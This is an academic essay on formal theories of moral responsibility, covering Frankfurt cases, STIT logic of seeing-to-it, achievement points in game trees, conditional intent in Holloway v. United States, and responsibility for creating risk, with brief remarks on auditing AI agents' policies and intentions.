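The tree gives Black a choice, but Frankfurt's example works without one. Frankfurt says that a machine programmed to do what Black does, or even natural forces with no will or design behind them, could take his place. Suppose an infallible device in Jones's brain will make him kill Smith if he doesn't do so on his own. The device makes no choices, so it has no decision point. The tree then has only Jones's decision, with two outcomes, and Smith dies in both.

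Smith's death is now certain from the start. Nobody can prevent it, so nobody is counterfactually or passively responsible for it. Nobody can see to it either, because every version of seeing-to-it requires that the result could have failed to occur. Jones is therefore not responsible for Smith's death under any of these definitions, although he has the same reasons as before and does the same thing.

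The seeing-to-it definitions exclude results that were already certain, so whether Jones counts as responsible depends on whether the device is perfectly reliable, even though it never operates. Suppose it fails once in a million times, and add Nature as an agent that decides whether it works. The tree once more includes an outcome in which Smith survives. When Jones kills Smith on his own, he guarantees a death that was not yet certain, and so he counts as responsible under the definitions.

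The exclusion keeps out trivial truths such as 2 + 2 = 4, which have nothing to do with anyone's actions. But it treats Smith's death the same way, even though his death is certain only because a second way of killing him is ready in case the first isn't used.

A causal model can keep the two apart. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, uses a version in which Jones poisons Smith, and Black would otherwise have manipulated Jones into shooting him. Three equations describe it:

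- Smith dies if Jones poisons him or shoots him.
- Jones shoots if Black manipulates him.
- Black manipulates Jones if Jones does not poison Smith.

Black's behavior here is as fixed as a machine's, and Smith dies whatever Jones does. Yet the poisoning is a cause of Smith's death under all three definitions of causation that Beckers applies. Jones also believed that the death depended on him, so Beckers counts him as responsible. The tree with a perfect device doesn't contain this information, because it shows that Smith dies in both outcomes but not how.

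### Flickers of freedom

Frankfurt concedes that it was in a way up to Jones whether he acted on his own or because of Black. Some defenders of the principle think this is enough to defend it. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls such leftover alternatives "flickers of freedom". A crude version of the defense is that Jones could at least have felt inclined to spare Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) points out that this alternative comes too early, and that an inclination may not be an action.

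A better version holds that Jones is responsible for killing Smith *on his own*, which he could have avoided, but not for killing Smith. The tree supports this because "Jones kills Smith on his own" is true only in j1, and Jones can guarantee at the start that it will be false by starting to decide against the killing. He is therefore counterfactually responsible for it in j1. This holds even if Black is a perfect machine, because the device makes it certain that Smith dies, but not that Jones kills him unprompted.

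Fischer objects that the alternative is not robust enough to matter. If Jones had not acted on his own, he would have become Black's puppet, and it is hard to see how that possibility could help make him responsible for what he actually did. Capes and Swenson (2016) reply in *Frankfurt cases* that Jones would still have freely refrained from deciding on his own. They compare him to Marla, who is wondering whether to go to a party. At a given moment she freely fails to decide to go, even though she hasn't decided to stay home.

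Robert Kane, who does not side with Frankfurt, finds it artificial to hold someone responsible for doing something on his own but not for doing it. Capes and Swenson answer with a case in which a man sees a mugging and can't be bothered to call the police, unaware that his phone is dead. He is to blame for not trying to call them, but not for failing to reach them. Capes and Swenson think he deserves as much blame as if the phone had worked, but for fewer things. In the same way, Jones may deserve full blame without being to blame for deciding to kill Smith.

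This seems a reasonable defense of the principle, but it is less useful for closing responsibility gaps. It still leaves nobody responsible for Smith's death, although someone is responsible for a more specific fact.

### The dilemma about prior signs

Kane and David Widerker raise a different objection to the example. Black needs a sign, such as the twitch, to know whether to step in. The sign that keeps him idle either determines what Jones will decide or does not determine it.

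If the sign determines Jones's decision, then something before the decision settled it. Many defenders of the principle believe that a person is not responsible for a decision that earlier causes determined, so they have no reason to agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't determine the decision, Jones can still change his mind after Black has relaxed. He then has a real alternative, so the example is no longer a counterexample to the principle.

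Both problems appear when we add the sign to the tree. If the sign leaves the decision open, Jones has a further decision point after Black has chosen not to act. He can guarantee Smith's survival at that point, so he is counterfactually responsible if he kills Smith. If the sign settles the decision, only one branch follows it, so Jones has no choice left to make. It would be wrong to treat the sign itself as his choice, because he doesn't control a twitch.

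Fischer accepts for the sake of argument that the sign determines the decision and that Jones may then not be responsible. But he replies that Jones would then be excused by the cause of his decision, not by Black, who did nothing. It is still irrelevant that Black left Jones no alternative.

Alfred Mele and David Robb offer a version without the sign. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will cause him to make the desired decision at a particular moment unless he makes it on his own then. The process doesn't monitor Jones or interfere with his thinking, which remains as undetermined as the principle's defenders require. Jones decides on his own, and he could not have decided otherwise. The tree with a perfect device fits this case better than Frankfurt's because Jones's two options are to decide on his own or not to, and there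 is no earlier twitch to explain.

Critics reply that the process must block every other decision Jones's brain could produce. If only one decision is physically possible, they see little difference between Black blocking the others and the state of Jones's brain determining this one. Mele and Robb's defenders can say that the blocked routes played no part in how Jones reached his decision. The disagreement is then about whether a barrier that nobody runs into can affect responsibility, which is close to the question Frankfurt's example was meant to settle.

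### Omissions

Frankfurt's verdict seems less general when we consider failures to act. In an example from Fischer and Mark Ravizza, John sees a child struggling in the sea and decides not to attempt a rescue because he doesn't want to make the effort. The child drowns. Unknown to John, sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching the child. Most people would blame him for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, since he could not have done so.

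The sharks, like Black, had no influence on what happened. Yet they seem to reduce John's responsibility, while Black does not seem to reduce Jones's. In 1991 Fischer and Ravizza concluded that responsibility for an action doesn't require the freedom to refrain from it, but responsibility for an omission requires the freedom to act. Fischer had suggested that this is because a person can guide what he does even without alternatives, but has nothing to guide when he does nothing.

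Fischer and Ravizza later withdrew the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that counts against it, in which a lazy lifeguard doesn't consider saving a swimmer. If he had considered it, a fear he didn't know he had would have paralyzed him. He couldn't have saved the swimmer, but he seems responsible for failing to, because the fear was never triggered and he failed only out of indifference. Capes and Swenson also want to treat actions and omissions alike, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They find it clear that the sharks limit John's responsibility, and infer that Black limits Jones's.

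The sharks example is a problem for anyone who wants to revise the definitions so that Jones is responsible even when Smith's death is certain. John can try or not try to save the child, and the child drowns either way. With a perfect device, Jones also has two options, and Smith dies either way. The two trees are identical except for the names, so no definition that uses only the tree can hold Jones responsible for Smith's death and excuse John for the child's. Supporting both verdicts requires some further difference between the cases, and the obvious candidate is that Jones's act killed Smith, while the sea killed the child.

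### What Black is responsible for

Philosophers have written a great deal about Jones but very little about Black. Frankfurt mentions Black's "sinister intent", but only to point out that it never comes into play and so doesn't change Jones's responsibility. In a related example by William Rowe, a woman throws a switch that sends a train towards a dog, while Peter stands ready to throw it if she doesn't. Rowe argues that she is responsible for the dog's death. Peter's role in the example, like Black's, is to make the result inevitable.

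Formal accounts apply to every agent in the model, so they have to cover Black too. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) found that their own account gave the wrong answer for a similar agent. One assassin can poison a victim in the morning. A second can shoot the victim in the early afternoon, when he can tell whether the victim has been poisoned. The second assassin plans to shoot only if the first has not used the poison. The first uses it, so the second never fires.

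Braham and van Hees count a person as contributing to a result if his strategy is a necessary part of some set of strategies that together guarantee it. The second assassin's plan guarantees the death by itself, since the victim dies of either poison or a bullet. The account therefore makes him a cause of the death, which they call clearly counterintuitive. They attribute the mistake to using a single-step table, which treats a conditional plan as something the agent did. They recommend applying the test to the actions in the game tree instead.

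Beckers makes the same complaint about their treatment of Frankfurt's example, in which they count Black's unused plan as a cause of Smith's death alongside Jones's act. He adds that philosophers generally take causes to be events, omissions or properties of events, and that a conditional strategy is none of these.

The answer is different if Black has done more than wait. In a well-known version by Fischer, Black is a neurosurgeon who secretly puts a device in Jones's brain during an operation. Installing it is an action, and a serious wrong even if the device never operates. If the tree begins before the operation and the device is perfect, Black's decision to install it guarantees Smith's death, which was not certain until then. By the standard of seeing-to-it, Black rather than Jones is responsible for the death, even though Jones killed Smith without help from the device.

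That verdict is hard to accept, and it arises only because the tree starts one move earlier. Braham and van Hees warn that the choice of game decides in advance whose conduct is judged. For example, a committee member who voted against a decision may look blameless if the game covers only the vote, but not if it also covers how the committee was formed and the vote could not have taken place without her agreeing to join.

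In Frankfurt's original example, Black watched Jones closely, told nobody what he wanted, and installed nothing. A stranger who watched Jones just as closely out of curiosity would have done the same. If Black bears any responsibility for Smith's death, it can only be because of what he was planning to do.

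## Responsibility for a plan that is never put to the test

Black and the waiting Governor both get what they want without doing anything, so a definition of responsibility can cover them only if it takes their plans into account. In one such definition, used by logicians, an agent *strategically sees to* a result if the result was not already certain and the agent follows a strategy that guarantees it.

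Let *s* be the agent's strategy, and let out(*s*) be the set of outcomes possible when the agent follows *s*, whatever the others do. The agent strategically sees to φ if φ holds at every outcome in out(*s*) and fails at some outcome of the tree. If Montana's Governor plans to refuse clemency, out(*s*) contains w1 and w2. The prisoner stays in prison in both and goes free in w3, so the Governor strategically sees to the prisoner's imprisonment. If the Governor plans to grant clemency, out(*s*) contains w1 and w3, so his plan guarantees neither imprisonment nor release.

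This looks like the natural extension of the single-step notion because it only replaces "choice" with "strategy". *Using STIT theory to talk about strategies* treats a single action as a "one-step" strategy, so a longer strategy is the same kind of thing with more steps. When all the agents choose once and at the same time, the two definitions agree.

### Saying that someone is following a strategy

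Computer scientists use a language called alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to state which results a group of agents can guarantee. ATL can express that a suitable strategy exists, but not that anyone is following it. In *Making strategies more explicit (but not too much)*, Broersen (2009) argues that this makes ATL too weak to express several important properties of systems with many agents, partly because it can't be used to reason about what follows if an agent performs a given strategy.

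The current position in a tree doesn't determine which strategy an agent is following. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, in *A STIT-extension of ATL*, therefore evaluate statements at a pair consisting of a state and a strategy. "The Governor strategically sees to it that the prisoner stays in prison" can then be true at the start of the tree under one strategy and false there under another. They also show that an agent who strategically sees to a result must have the power to guarantee it. The converse fails because an agent can have that power without using it.

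Broersen, Herzig and Troquard note in *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency* that philosophers have allowed a strategy to leave open what to do at points that the strategy itself rules out. Even under these versions of the theory, the Governor needs a plan, because it is the Board's denial, rather than his own strategy, that keeps him from reaching his decision point.

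### Two Governors with the same record

Call a Governor who would refuse clemency hostile and one who would grant it willing. The verdicts are as follows:

| Outcome | Governor | Who strategically sees to the result |
|---|---|---|
| w1: the Board denies | hostile | Board and Governor |
| w1: the Board denies | willing | Board |
| w2: the Board recommends, the Governor refuses | hostile | Governor |
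| w3: the Board recommends, the Governor grants | willing | nobody |

Deliberative seeing-to-it gives these same verdicts for the sealed letters, row by row, so the verdicts would be the same if the Governor moved first. Strategic seeing-to-it applies to trees but does not use the order of moves.

The first two rows contain the puzzle: the hostile Governor is responsible and the willing one is not, although their records are identical.

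A third Governor hasn't read the file and has no idea what he would do. He fits neither row, because the definition assumes that every agent commits to a strategy at the start and keeps to it. Adding a row for agents without a plan would require deciding how firm an inclination must be to count as a plan, because a Governor who leans towards refusal but might still be talked out of it has not guaranteed anything.

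Broersen and colleagues discuss a similar worry. A person who sets off for the railway station may decide halfway there to go to a café instead, so it is unclear how he could already be performing the strategy of going to the station. They reply that we constantly say that people are committed to a strategy, or that they believe someone else is performing one, and that these statements would make no sense if "performing a strategy" had no meaning. This is a good defense of the concept, but it mainly supports using it inside statements about what someone intends or believes. Broersen and colleagues admit that it may seem strange to ask whether the claim that someone is performing a strategy is true on its own, but a verdict of responsibility that rests on strategic seeing-to-it depends on the answer.

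### Finding out what the Governor would have done

Shi and Naumov reject strategic seeing-to-it as a general definition of responsibility for two reasons. The first is that only the Governor can tell which strategy he is following in w1.

A murderer who leaves no evidence is still responsible for the murder, and we would not change the definition of murder because the police cannot solve the case. So the objection that a plan is hard to observe is weak if it concerns only proof. It is stronger against a definition that is supposed to assign responsibility based on the outcome, since w1 is compatible with both verdicts.

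The problem of proof is more serious for some agents than for others. Shi and Naumov accept that one can sometimes observe a strategy, and they mention autonomous agents programmed in advance. Suppose the Governor's office uses a program to answer the Board's recommendations. After a denial, an auditor could read the program, or run it again on a recommendation and see what it does. If the program always responds the same way to the same input, either method settles what it would have done. If a human Governor makes the decision, the auditor can only ask him what he would have done.

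Many artificial agents learn their behavior from training, so there may be no readable rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a way to examine such an agent after the event, using a record of what happened and the agent's policy, which fixes how it behaves in each situation. The method computes a score for "agency" and another called the "intention quotient". If the agency score is high enough, a high quotient is evidence that the agent intended the result, and a low one is evidence that it did not. If the quotient falls in between, the method generates counterfactual scenarios, which are similar situations that did not occur, and scores the agent on those too. For the Governor's program, the obvious scenario to generate is one in which the Board recommends clemency.

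Another approach is to test the agent under pressure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari designed by drawing on American case law and philosophical texts. The test covers purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. To assess purpose, an evaluator checks whether the system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to redirect it. At the lowest level of purpose, the system only reacts, and at the next it can restate a goal but is easily diverted from it. This is relevant to the undecided Governor because a system at either level may not have a goal stable enough for anyone to say what it was planning.

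Without access to the policy, prediction is much harder. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests a model that is given the first half of a simulated agent's path and infers what the agent wants and believes. The researchers then change the inferred desire or belief, have the model predict which goal the agent would pursue, and check the prediction by making the same change in the simulator. The model's first choice matched the simulator's result 6 to 22% of the time, and its top five choices included that result 33 to 47% of the time. These results are well above chance, but a court would want better evidence. The model also had half a path, whereas in w1 the Governor has not moved at all.

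We can also read too much into what an agent does. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on AI "scheming" for describing models as having beliefs, preferences and goals when the findings often don't justify it. Running a program on the branch not taken shows what it would have done there. That is enough for strategic seeing-to-it, which requires only a strategy, but it doesn't show whether the program wanted the prisoner to stay in prison.

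### A guilty mind without a guilty act

The second objection applies even if everyone knows the plan. Shi and Naumov point out that strategic seeing-to-it assigns responsibility based on what agents planned. Lawyers distinguish the guilty act (*actus reus*) from the guilty mind (*mens rea*), and a crime commonly requires the act. In w1 the hostile Governor has taken no action, so Shi and Naumov conclude that he should not be responsible for seeing to the prisoner's imprisonment.

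In the Montana tree, the Governor doesn't choose to wait, because he has no decision to make before the Board acts. He waits whatever he is planning, and so does the willing Governor. But the tree may leave out an earlier choice. Governor Bullock wrote to the Board before it decided, so a point could be added where the Governor either writes a letter in support of clemency or keeps silent.

Suppose he keeps silent and the Board denies clemency. The path of play now includes a choice of his, but his silence alone doesn't guarantee that the prisoner stays in prison, because the Board could still have recommended clemency and he could then have granted it. Only his silence together with his plan to refuse guarantees that outcome. The verdict under strategic seeing-to-it is the same as before, and it still depends on the plan.

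The Governor's silence can make him passively responsible. If a letter would have persuaded the Board, he could have freed the prisoner by writing one and then granting clemency. The same is true of a Governor who was willing to grant clemency but never got round to writing. If the Board would have denied clemency anyway, as it did in Beach's case despite the letter, neither Governor is passively responsible. Passive responsibility therefore depends on how the Board would have responded, whatever the Governor planned to do.

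A duty to speak makes only a limited difference. If a law requires the Governor to give the Board his opinion before it votes, a Governor who says nothing has broken the law, and people can blame him for that even though he made no visible move. But the hostile Governor and the willing one have broken it in the same way. The hostile Governor may deserve more blame if he kept silent in order to keep the prisoner in prison, just as a witness who hides evidence deserves more blame than one who forgets to mention it. His intention then affects how we judge an omission that actually took place and doesn't have to substitute for one.

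The program is different because somebody had to install it. If an official sets it to refuse every recommendation, and nobody can change it afterwards, he is in the position of the surgeon who puts a device in Jones's brain. He has acted, even if the Board denies clemency and the program never runs. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts use an AI system's goal-directedness as a substitute for a guilty mind, and look at the purpose for which people designed and deployed it. One of its examples is a reward function built to get around copyright protections, which it treats as direct evidence of an intent to infringe. On this approach, a court can learn about a plan from the system's design before anything has triggered the plan, and designing the system is also an act.

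### The carjacker who would have used his gun

Criminal law gives considerable weight to intentions once someone has acted. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) explains that intent usually affects how culpable someone is for a harm, but can also be part of what makes the behavior wrong. In the United States, for example, possessing certain drugs is a federal crime, and possessing them with intent to distribute is a more serious one. The law of attempts punishes people whose plans fail, but only if they have done something towards carrying them out. The hostile Governor in w1 has not yet done so.

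The closest legal parallel to his conditional plan is the US Supreme Court's *Holloway v. United States* (1999). François Holloway and an armed accomplice followed cars until the drivers parked. The accomplice then drew a gun and threatened to shoot unless the driver handed over the keys. The accomplice later testified that they planned to steal the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". The only violence occurred when Holloway punched a driver who hesitated. Under the federal statute, carjacking was a crime only if the carjacker acted "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The trial judge told the jury that intending to harm the drivers if they refused to give up their cars was enough, and the jury convicted Holloway.

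The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the statute concerns the carjacker's state of mind at the moment he demands or takes the car. If he has decided by then to shoot a driver who resists, he has the required intent, whatever the driver does next. Holloway wanted the statute to cover only carjackers who tried to hurt the driver, or who meant to do so even if the driver cooperated. Stevens replied that this reading would turn the statute's intent requirement into a requirement of a second guilty act.

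He also relied on a 1912 Illinois case in which a union organizer pointed a gun at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and quit work. The court found a specific intent to kill, even though the worker could save himself by obeying. Stevens concluded that a defendant cannot escape an intent by making it depend on a condition he has no right to impose. The Model Penal Code, an influential set of model laws, also treats a conditional purpose as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. A person who plans to take an umbrella only if it turns out to be his own does not intend to steal.

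Under this ruling, the prosecution has to prove that the carjacker would at least have tried to hurt the driver if he had needed to, so an empty threat is not enough. Suppose one carjacker is bluffing and another would really shoot. If both drivers hand over their keys at once, the two carjackers have made the same moves and got the same result, like our two Governors in w1, but only the second has the intent that the statute requires. American law therefore sometimes lets a person's guilt depend on an untested plan, even though such plans are hard to observe.

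Justice Antonin Scalia thought that the US Supreme Court had misread the ordinary meaning of "intent". Someone whose friend is seriously ill would not say "I intend to go to his funeral next week", he argued, because the plan depends on an event that the speaker hopes won't happen. In the same way, a carjacker may have an intent to kill if resisted without having an intent to kill. Scalia worried that if other statutes were read as the majority read this one, a man who buys cocaine for himself, but tells his wife that he could always resell it in an emergency, might be guilty of possessing it with intent to distribute. He also found it plausible that Congress had wanted to reach only the more savage carjackers, who kill drivers even after getting the car.

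His practical objection is close to Shi and Naumov's first one. It is hard to prove what a defendant intended, and much harder to prove what he planned to do in a situation he hoped to avoid and may never have thought about. Prosecutors will seldom have an accomplice willing to tell them the plan. Thomas (1999), in *Holloway v. United States*, dissented on narrower grounds. Unlike some state codes, federal law had no general provision treating conditional intent as intent, and he did not think the idea was well enough established to presume that Congress had it in mind.

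In the carjacker's decision tree, he first chooses whether to demand the car. If he does, the driver yields or resists, and if the driver resists, the carjacker shoots or gives up. After the demand, the tree has the same shape as the clemency tree, with the driver in the Board's place and the carjacker in the Governor's. But by the time the driver chooses, the carjacker has already pointed a gun at him and demanded his keys, and the Governor has done nothing comparable in w1. The demand also influences the driver, who yields because he fears being shot, whereas the Board doesn't know what the Governor is planning. The Governor would be more like the carjacker if he had told the Board that he would refuse any recommendation, and the Board had denied clemency for that reason. Even then, the law would allow the refusal he announced, whereas nobody has a right to shoot a driver who resists.

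In one respect the Governor's intention is less conditional than the carjacker's. The carjacker would prefer not to shoot anyone, so the harm depends on the condition. The hostile Governor wants the prisoner to stay in prison whatever the Board does, and only his own part in it is conditional. Given Scalia's point about ordinary English, we could still say that the Governor intends the prisoner to stay in prison, but we could say that he intends to refuse clemency only if we added the condition.

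*Holloway* also does not make anyone responsible for a shooting that never happened. Holloway was guilty of taking cars, which he had done, and his intention made this a federal crime. The statute set a maximum of 15 years for carjackings without serious injury, 25 years if someone was seriously injured, and life imprisonment or death if someone died. An intention to shoot was enough for the 15-year maximum, but the higher penalties required a serious injury or death.

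### Putting intentions into the model

Since the hostile and willing Governors differ only in their minds, an obvious remedy is to add minds to the model. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, extend the logic of seeing-to-it with operators for what an agent knows, believes and intends. They also add operators for what the agent ought to do. They distinguish six modes of responsibility:

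| | Active (contribution) | Passive (omission) |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | The agent sees to the result. | The result holds and the agent did not see to its opposite. |
| **Informational** | The agent knowingly sees to the result. | The result holds and the agent knowingly refrained from preventing it. |
| **Motivational** | The agent intentionally sees to the result. | The result holds and the agent intentionally refrained from preventing it. |

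Taken literally, the passive causal mode applies to everybody. If the prisoner stays in prison, nobody saw to his release, so every agent in the model is passively responsible in the causal sense. This is weaker than passive responsibility as Lorini and his colleagues define it, because it doesn't require that the agent could have made a difference. Any further distinction between the agents has to come from their knowledge, intentions and duties.

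They do it well in w2. When the Governor refuses, his choice guarantees that the prisoner stays in prison, and he both knows and intends this. If he ought to have freed the prisoner, he deserves the highest of four degrees of blame. The second degree is for an agent who knows what he is failing to do but doesn't intend it, the third is for one who intends it without knowing, and the lowest is for one who neither knows nor intends it. Praise has the same four degrees. This ranking gives knowledge more weight than intention, which is not obviously right. Many people would think worse of someone who set out to do harm and didn't realize he had succeeded than of someone who foresaw the harm without intending it.

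In w1 the six modes do not distinguish the two Governors. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen represent an agent's intentions as sets of situations, and the agent intends anything that is true in every situation in one of the sets. One of these sets is always the set of all situations the agent considers possible before choosing, so an agent trivially intends anything that is already certain. While the Board is deciding, the Governor has no move, and it is certain that he is not at that moment guaranteeing the prisoner's release. Both Governors therefore count as intentionally refraining from guaranteeing his release. Neither is actively responsible, because neither is guaranteeing that the prisoner stays in prison. Neither is to blame, because in this logic an agent ought to do only what all of its best available actions would achieve, and no action available to either Governor at that moment would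 free the prisoner.

The intention operator can still express the difference, since "the Governor intends that the prisoner stay in prison" can be true of the hostile Governor and false of the willing one, but none of the six modes uses this statement. One could add a mode that puts a strategy inside the intention, so that the Governor intends to follow a strategy that guarantees imprisonment. Broersen and colleagues said the strategic operator was needed for statements of this sort, and this one would describe the hostile Governor accurately. It would still be open to question, as in the second objection, whether this makes him *responsible* for the prisoner's staying in prison.

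Another approach defines intention through reasons for acting. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarizes a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent causes an outcome intentionally if some alternative would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. The outcome was then the agent's reason for choosing as it did. Suppose the Governor refuses clemency in w2 only because he wants the prisoner to stay in prison. If the prisoner were certain to stay there anyway, signing the papers would have been just as good for the Governor, so he causes the imprisonment intentionally. A Governor who refuses in order to please his party would still have a reason to refuse, so by this test the imprisonment is a side effect of his choice.

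In w1 the hostile Governor has the same reason for his plan, but Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its action was an actual cause of it. The Governor took no action, so he may have intended the prisoner to stay in prison, but he did not intentionally *cause* it. This definition requires both an intention and an action, and it gives the result Shi and Naumov wanted.

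### Responsibility for a risk

The hostile Governor might be responsible for reducing the prisoner's chances rather than for the result. That would be a reason to blame him whatever the Board decided. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent can be responsible for creating a substantial risk when it had a more prudent option, even if nothing bad happens. Leaving a gun where a child can reach it, for example, is an offence in itself, and so is reckless driving.

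The first example is a health care advisor, an artificial agent that prescribes treatments. A patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and three treatments lower this to 55%, 30% and 10%. Because the advisor cannot guarantee survival with any of them, it is not responsible for the patient's death under the usual counterfactual definition, even if it prescribes the worst treatment. In the second example, a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its present speed. It can keep that speed, accelerate and raise the risk to 0.005%, or stop at a parking lot and remove the risk. Under the usual definition, the car is responsible if it keeps its speed and has an accident, because it could have stopped, but it is not responsible for anything if it accelerates and no accident happens.

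Gladyshev and colleagues compare several alternatives. One makes an agent responsible if the risk exceeds a fixed threshold and the agent could have kept it at or below that level. They point out that laws against endangering others don't usually state a number. They therefore also define responsibility for failing to choose the lowest possible risk, and responsibility for increasing the risk:

| Choice | Change in risk | Responsible for not minimizing risk | Responsible for increasing risk |
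|---|---|---|---|
| Worst treatment | 60% to 55% | yes | no |
| Middle treatment | 60% to 30% | yes | no |
| Best treatment | 60% to 10% | no | no |
| Keep speed | stays at 0.001% | yes | no |
| Accelerate | 0.001% to 0.005% | yes | yes |
| Stop | 0.001% to 0 | no | no |

Neither definition works for both examples. If agents must minimize risk, a car is at fault for driving normally. If they only have to avoid increasing it, an advisor who prescribes the worst treatment is not at fault, because even that treatment is better than none. Gladyshev and colleagues accept that different situations call for different definitions, and they consider the logic for stating those definitions their main contribution. All of their definitions also require the agent to know which action would have reduced the risk. It isn't enough to know that such an action exists, just as someone can't open a safe by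 knowing that it has a password without knowing what the password is.

These definitions remove an element of luck. The car that accelerates is equally responsible whether or not it crashes, since the risk was the same in both cases. One might hope to judge the Governor similarly, whatever the Board did. Suppose the Board is as likely to recommend clemency as to deny it. The prisoner then has a 50% chance of going free if the Governor is willing, and no chance if he is hostile. If adopting a plan were an action, a Governor who went from willing to hostile would have raised the chance of continued imprisonment from 50% to 100%, and he would be responsible for this even in w1.

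But in these models risks come from actions, and deciding is not one of them. Both Governors only wait, so they take the same risk. Gladyshev and colleagues drop the requirement that the harm occur, but they still require the agent to do something. The carjacker meets this requirement as soon as he draws his gun, because he puts the driver in danger even if the driver hands over the keys. The danger is greater if he would really shoot than if he is bluffing, which is a reason to treat the two cases differently even when nobody gets hurt.

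## Responsibility for removing the last alternative

Under strategic seeing-to-it, the verdict on a waiting Governor depends on a plan that nobody else can see. The older *achievement* sense of seeing to a result depends only on the moves that agents actually make. An agent sees to a result in this sense if the agent's move removes the last possibility that the result will not occur.

Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed this notion in 1988, seven years before Horty and Belnap's paper on the deliberative version. Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, explains that the deliberative version is about what an agent's present choice secures for the future, while the achievement version starts from something that is already the case and traces it to an earlier choice. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, sets two conditions on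 that earlier choice. It must have guaranteed the result whatever else happened, and the result could still have failed to occur until the agent made it.

### The achievement point

Shi and Naumov adapt the idea to game trees. Let *X* be the set of outcomes in which the result holds. A point *n* is an *achievement point* for *X* by an agent if:

1. the agent chooses at the point directly before *n*;
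2. from that earlier point, play could still end outside *X*;
3. from *n*, play can end only in *X*.

In w1, the Board sees to the prisoner's imprisonment, because its denial of clemency removed the only outcome in which he goes free. In w2, the Governor sees to his imprisonment, because the Board's recommendation left release possible until the Governor refused. In w3, the Governor sees to the prisoner's release, because the Governor could still have refused until he signed.

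An achievement point can come before the end of play. The statement "the Governor gets to decide" is true in w2 and w3, and the Board makes it certain by recommending clemency. On the path to w3, the Board therefore sees to it that the Governor decides, and the Governor sees to the release.

### Why there is exactly one

Suppose a result occurred but was not certain at the start. Each point on the path of play has a set of outcomes that play can still reach. This set never grows, since a move can only rule outcomes out. At the start it includes at least one outcome in which the result fails, and at the end it contains only the actual outcome, in which the result holds. So there is a first point at which the result holds in every outcome in the set, and this is an achievement point.

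No earlier point on the path qualifies, because its list still includes a failure. No later point qualifies, because the list already had no failures before the move that led to it. Each decision point belongs to a single agent, so exactly one agent sees to the result. Shi first stated this lemma without requiring that the result could have failed. Shi and Naumov add that requirement, which is necessary because a result that could not have failed has no alternatives for an agent to remove.

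The proof also requires agents to move one at a time. Belnap and Perloff's original theory lets them choose simultaneously. In that case, as with the sealed letters, it can happen that two agents both see to a result, or that neither does.

### A verdict from the visible path

An observer needs only the tree and the path of play to apply the definition, and doesn't have to know what any agent was planning. The Governor makes no move in w1, so he doesn't see to the prisoner's imprisonment, whether he was hostile or willing. In Frankfurt's story, when Jones kills Smith on his own, Jones sees to Smith's death and Black does not.

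The order of moves matters here, unlike in strategic seeing-to-it. If the Board and the Governor both oppose clemency, whoever moves first sees to the imprisonment, because the first refusal guarantees it. If both support clemency, whoever moves second sees to the release.

That last verdict is hard to accept. The Board's support was just as necessary as the Governor's, and the Governor gets sole credit only because he signed second. If a release needed ten signatures, the last person to sign would get all the credit. Shi and Naumov object that the Governor didn't guarantee the release when we consider the procedure as a whole. At the start, he didn't have the power to guarantee it, because the Board could have denied clemency before he had any say.

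He did have that power once the Board had recommended clemency, and he used it. Someone who thinks seeing to a result means settling a question that others left open could therefore accept the verdict. The objection is stronger if seeing to a result means being responsible for the whole course of events that led to it.

### The doctor who waits six days

In another of Shi's examples, a doctor has a duty to try her best to cure her patients. One patient is in danger of dying, and a treatment is sure to cure her. The doctor leaves her unattended for six days, then treats and cures her on the seventh. By giving the treatment, the doctor removes the last possibility of the patient's death, so she sees to the cure in the achievement sense. Shi thinks the doctor doesn't deserve praise for the cure, because the patient might have died on any of the first six days.

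Shi and Naumov later added a deadline, so that the patient will die within a week if the doctor doesn't treat her. They model the case as a game between the doctor and Nature. Each day the doctor can treat the patient or wait. If the doctor waits, Nature can let the patient die.

The definition assigns this doctor the same responsibility as one who treats the patient immediately. If the patient has a one-in-ten chance of dying on each day without treatment, she has only a 53% chance of surviving the first six days, yet the doctor gets full credit for the cure if she does survive them.

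The verdict is worse if the patient dies on the third day. The doctor could still have cured her until then, so Nature removes the last alternative to her death. The doctor therefore doesn't see to the death, although she could have prevented it by doing her job. Counterfactual responsibility does better here. The doctor had the power to guarantee a cure on the first day, so she counts as responsible for the death.

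Shi stipulates that the treatment always works. If it failed even once in a thousand times, the tree would need a move by Nature after the treatment. That move would make the cure certain, so even a doctor who treated the patient at once would not see to the cure.

A defender of the notion could say that the late doctor did cure her patient, and that we should blame her separately for the six days of danger. This seems right as a description of what she did. But then the fact that she saw to the cure doesn't imply that she deserves praise for it. Under Shi's combined definition she gets no credit, because she gave up her power to guarantee the cure when she waited on the first day.

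### When there is no last choice

In a finite tree, every path has a last move, so the search for an achievement point always ends. Belnap describes a case where the search never ends. A runner finishes a mile in ten minutes at a steady pace. She has frequent opportunities to drop out, with no last one before the finish. She clearly sees to it that she finishes in ten minutes, but no single choice guarantees this, because she can still drop out after each one.

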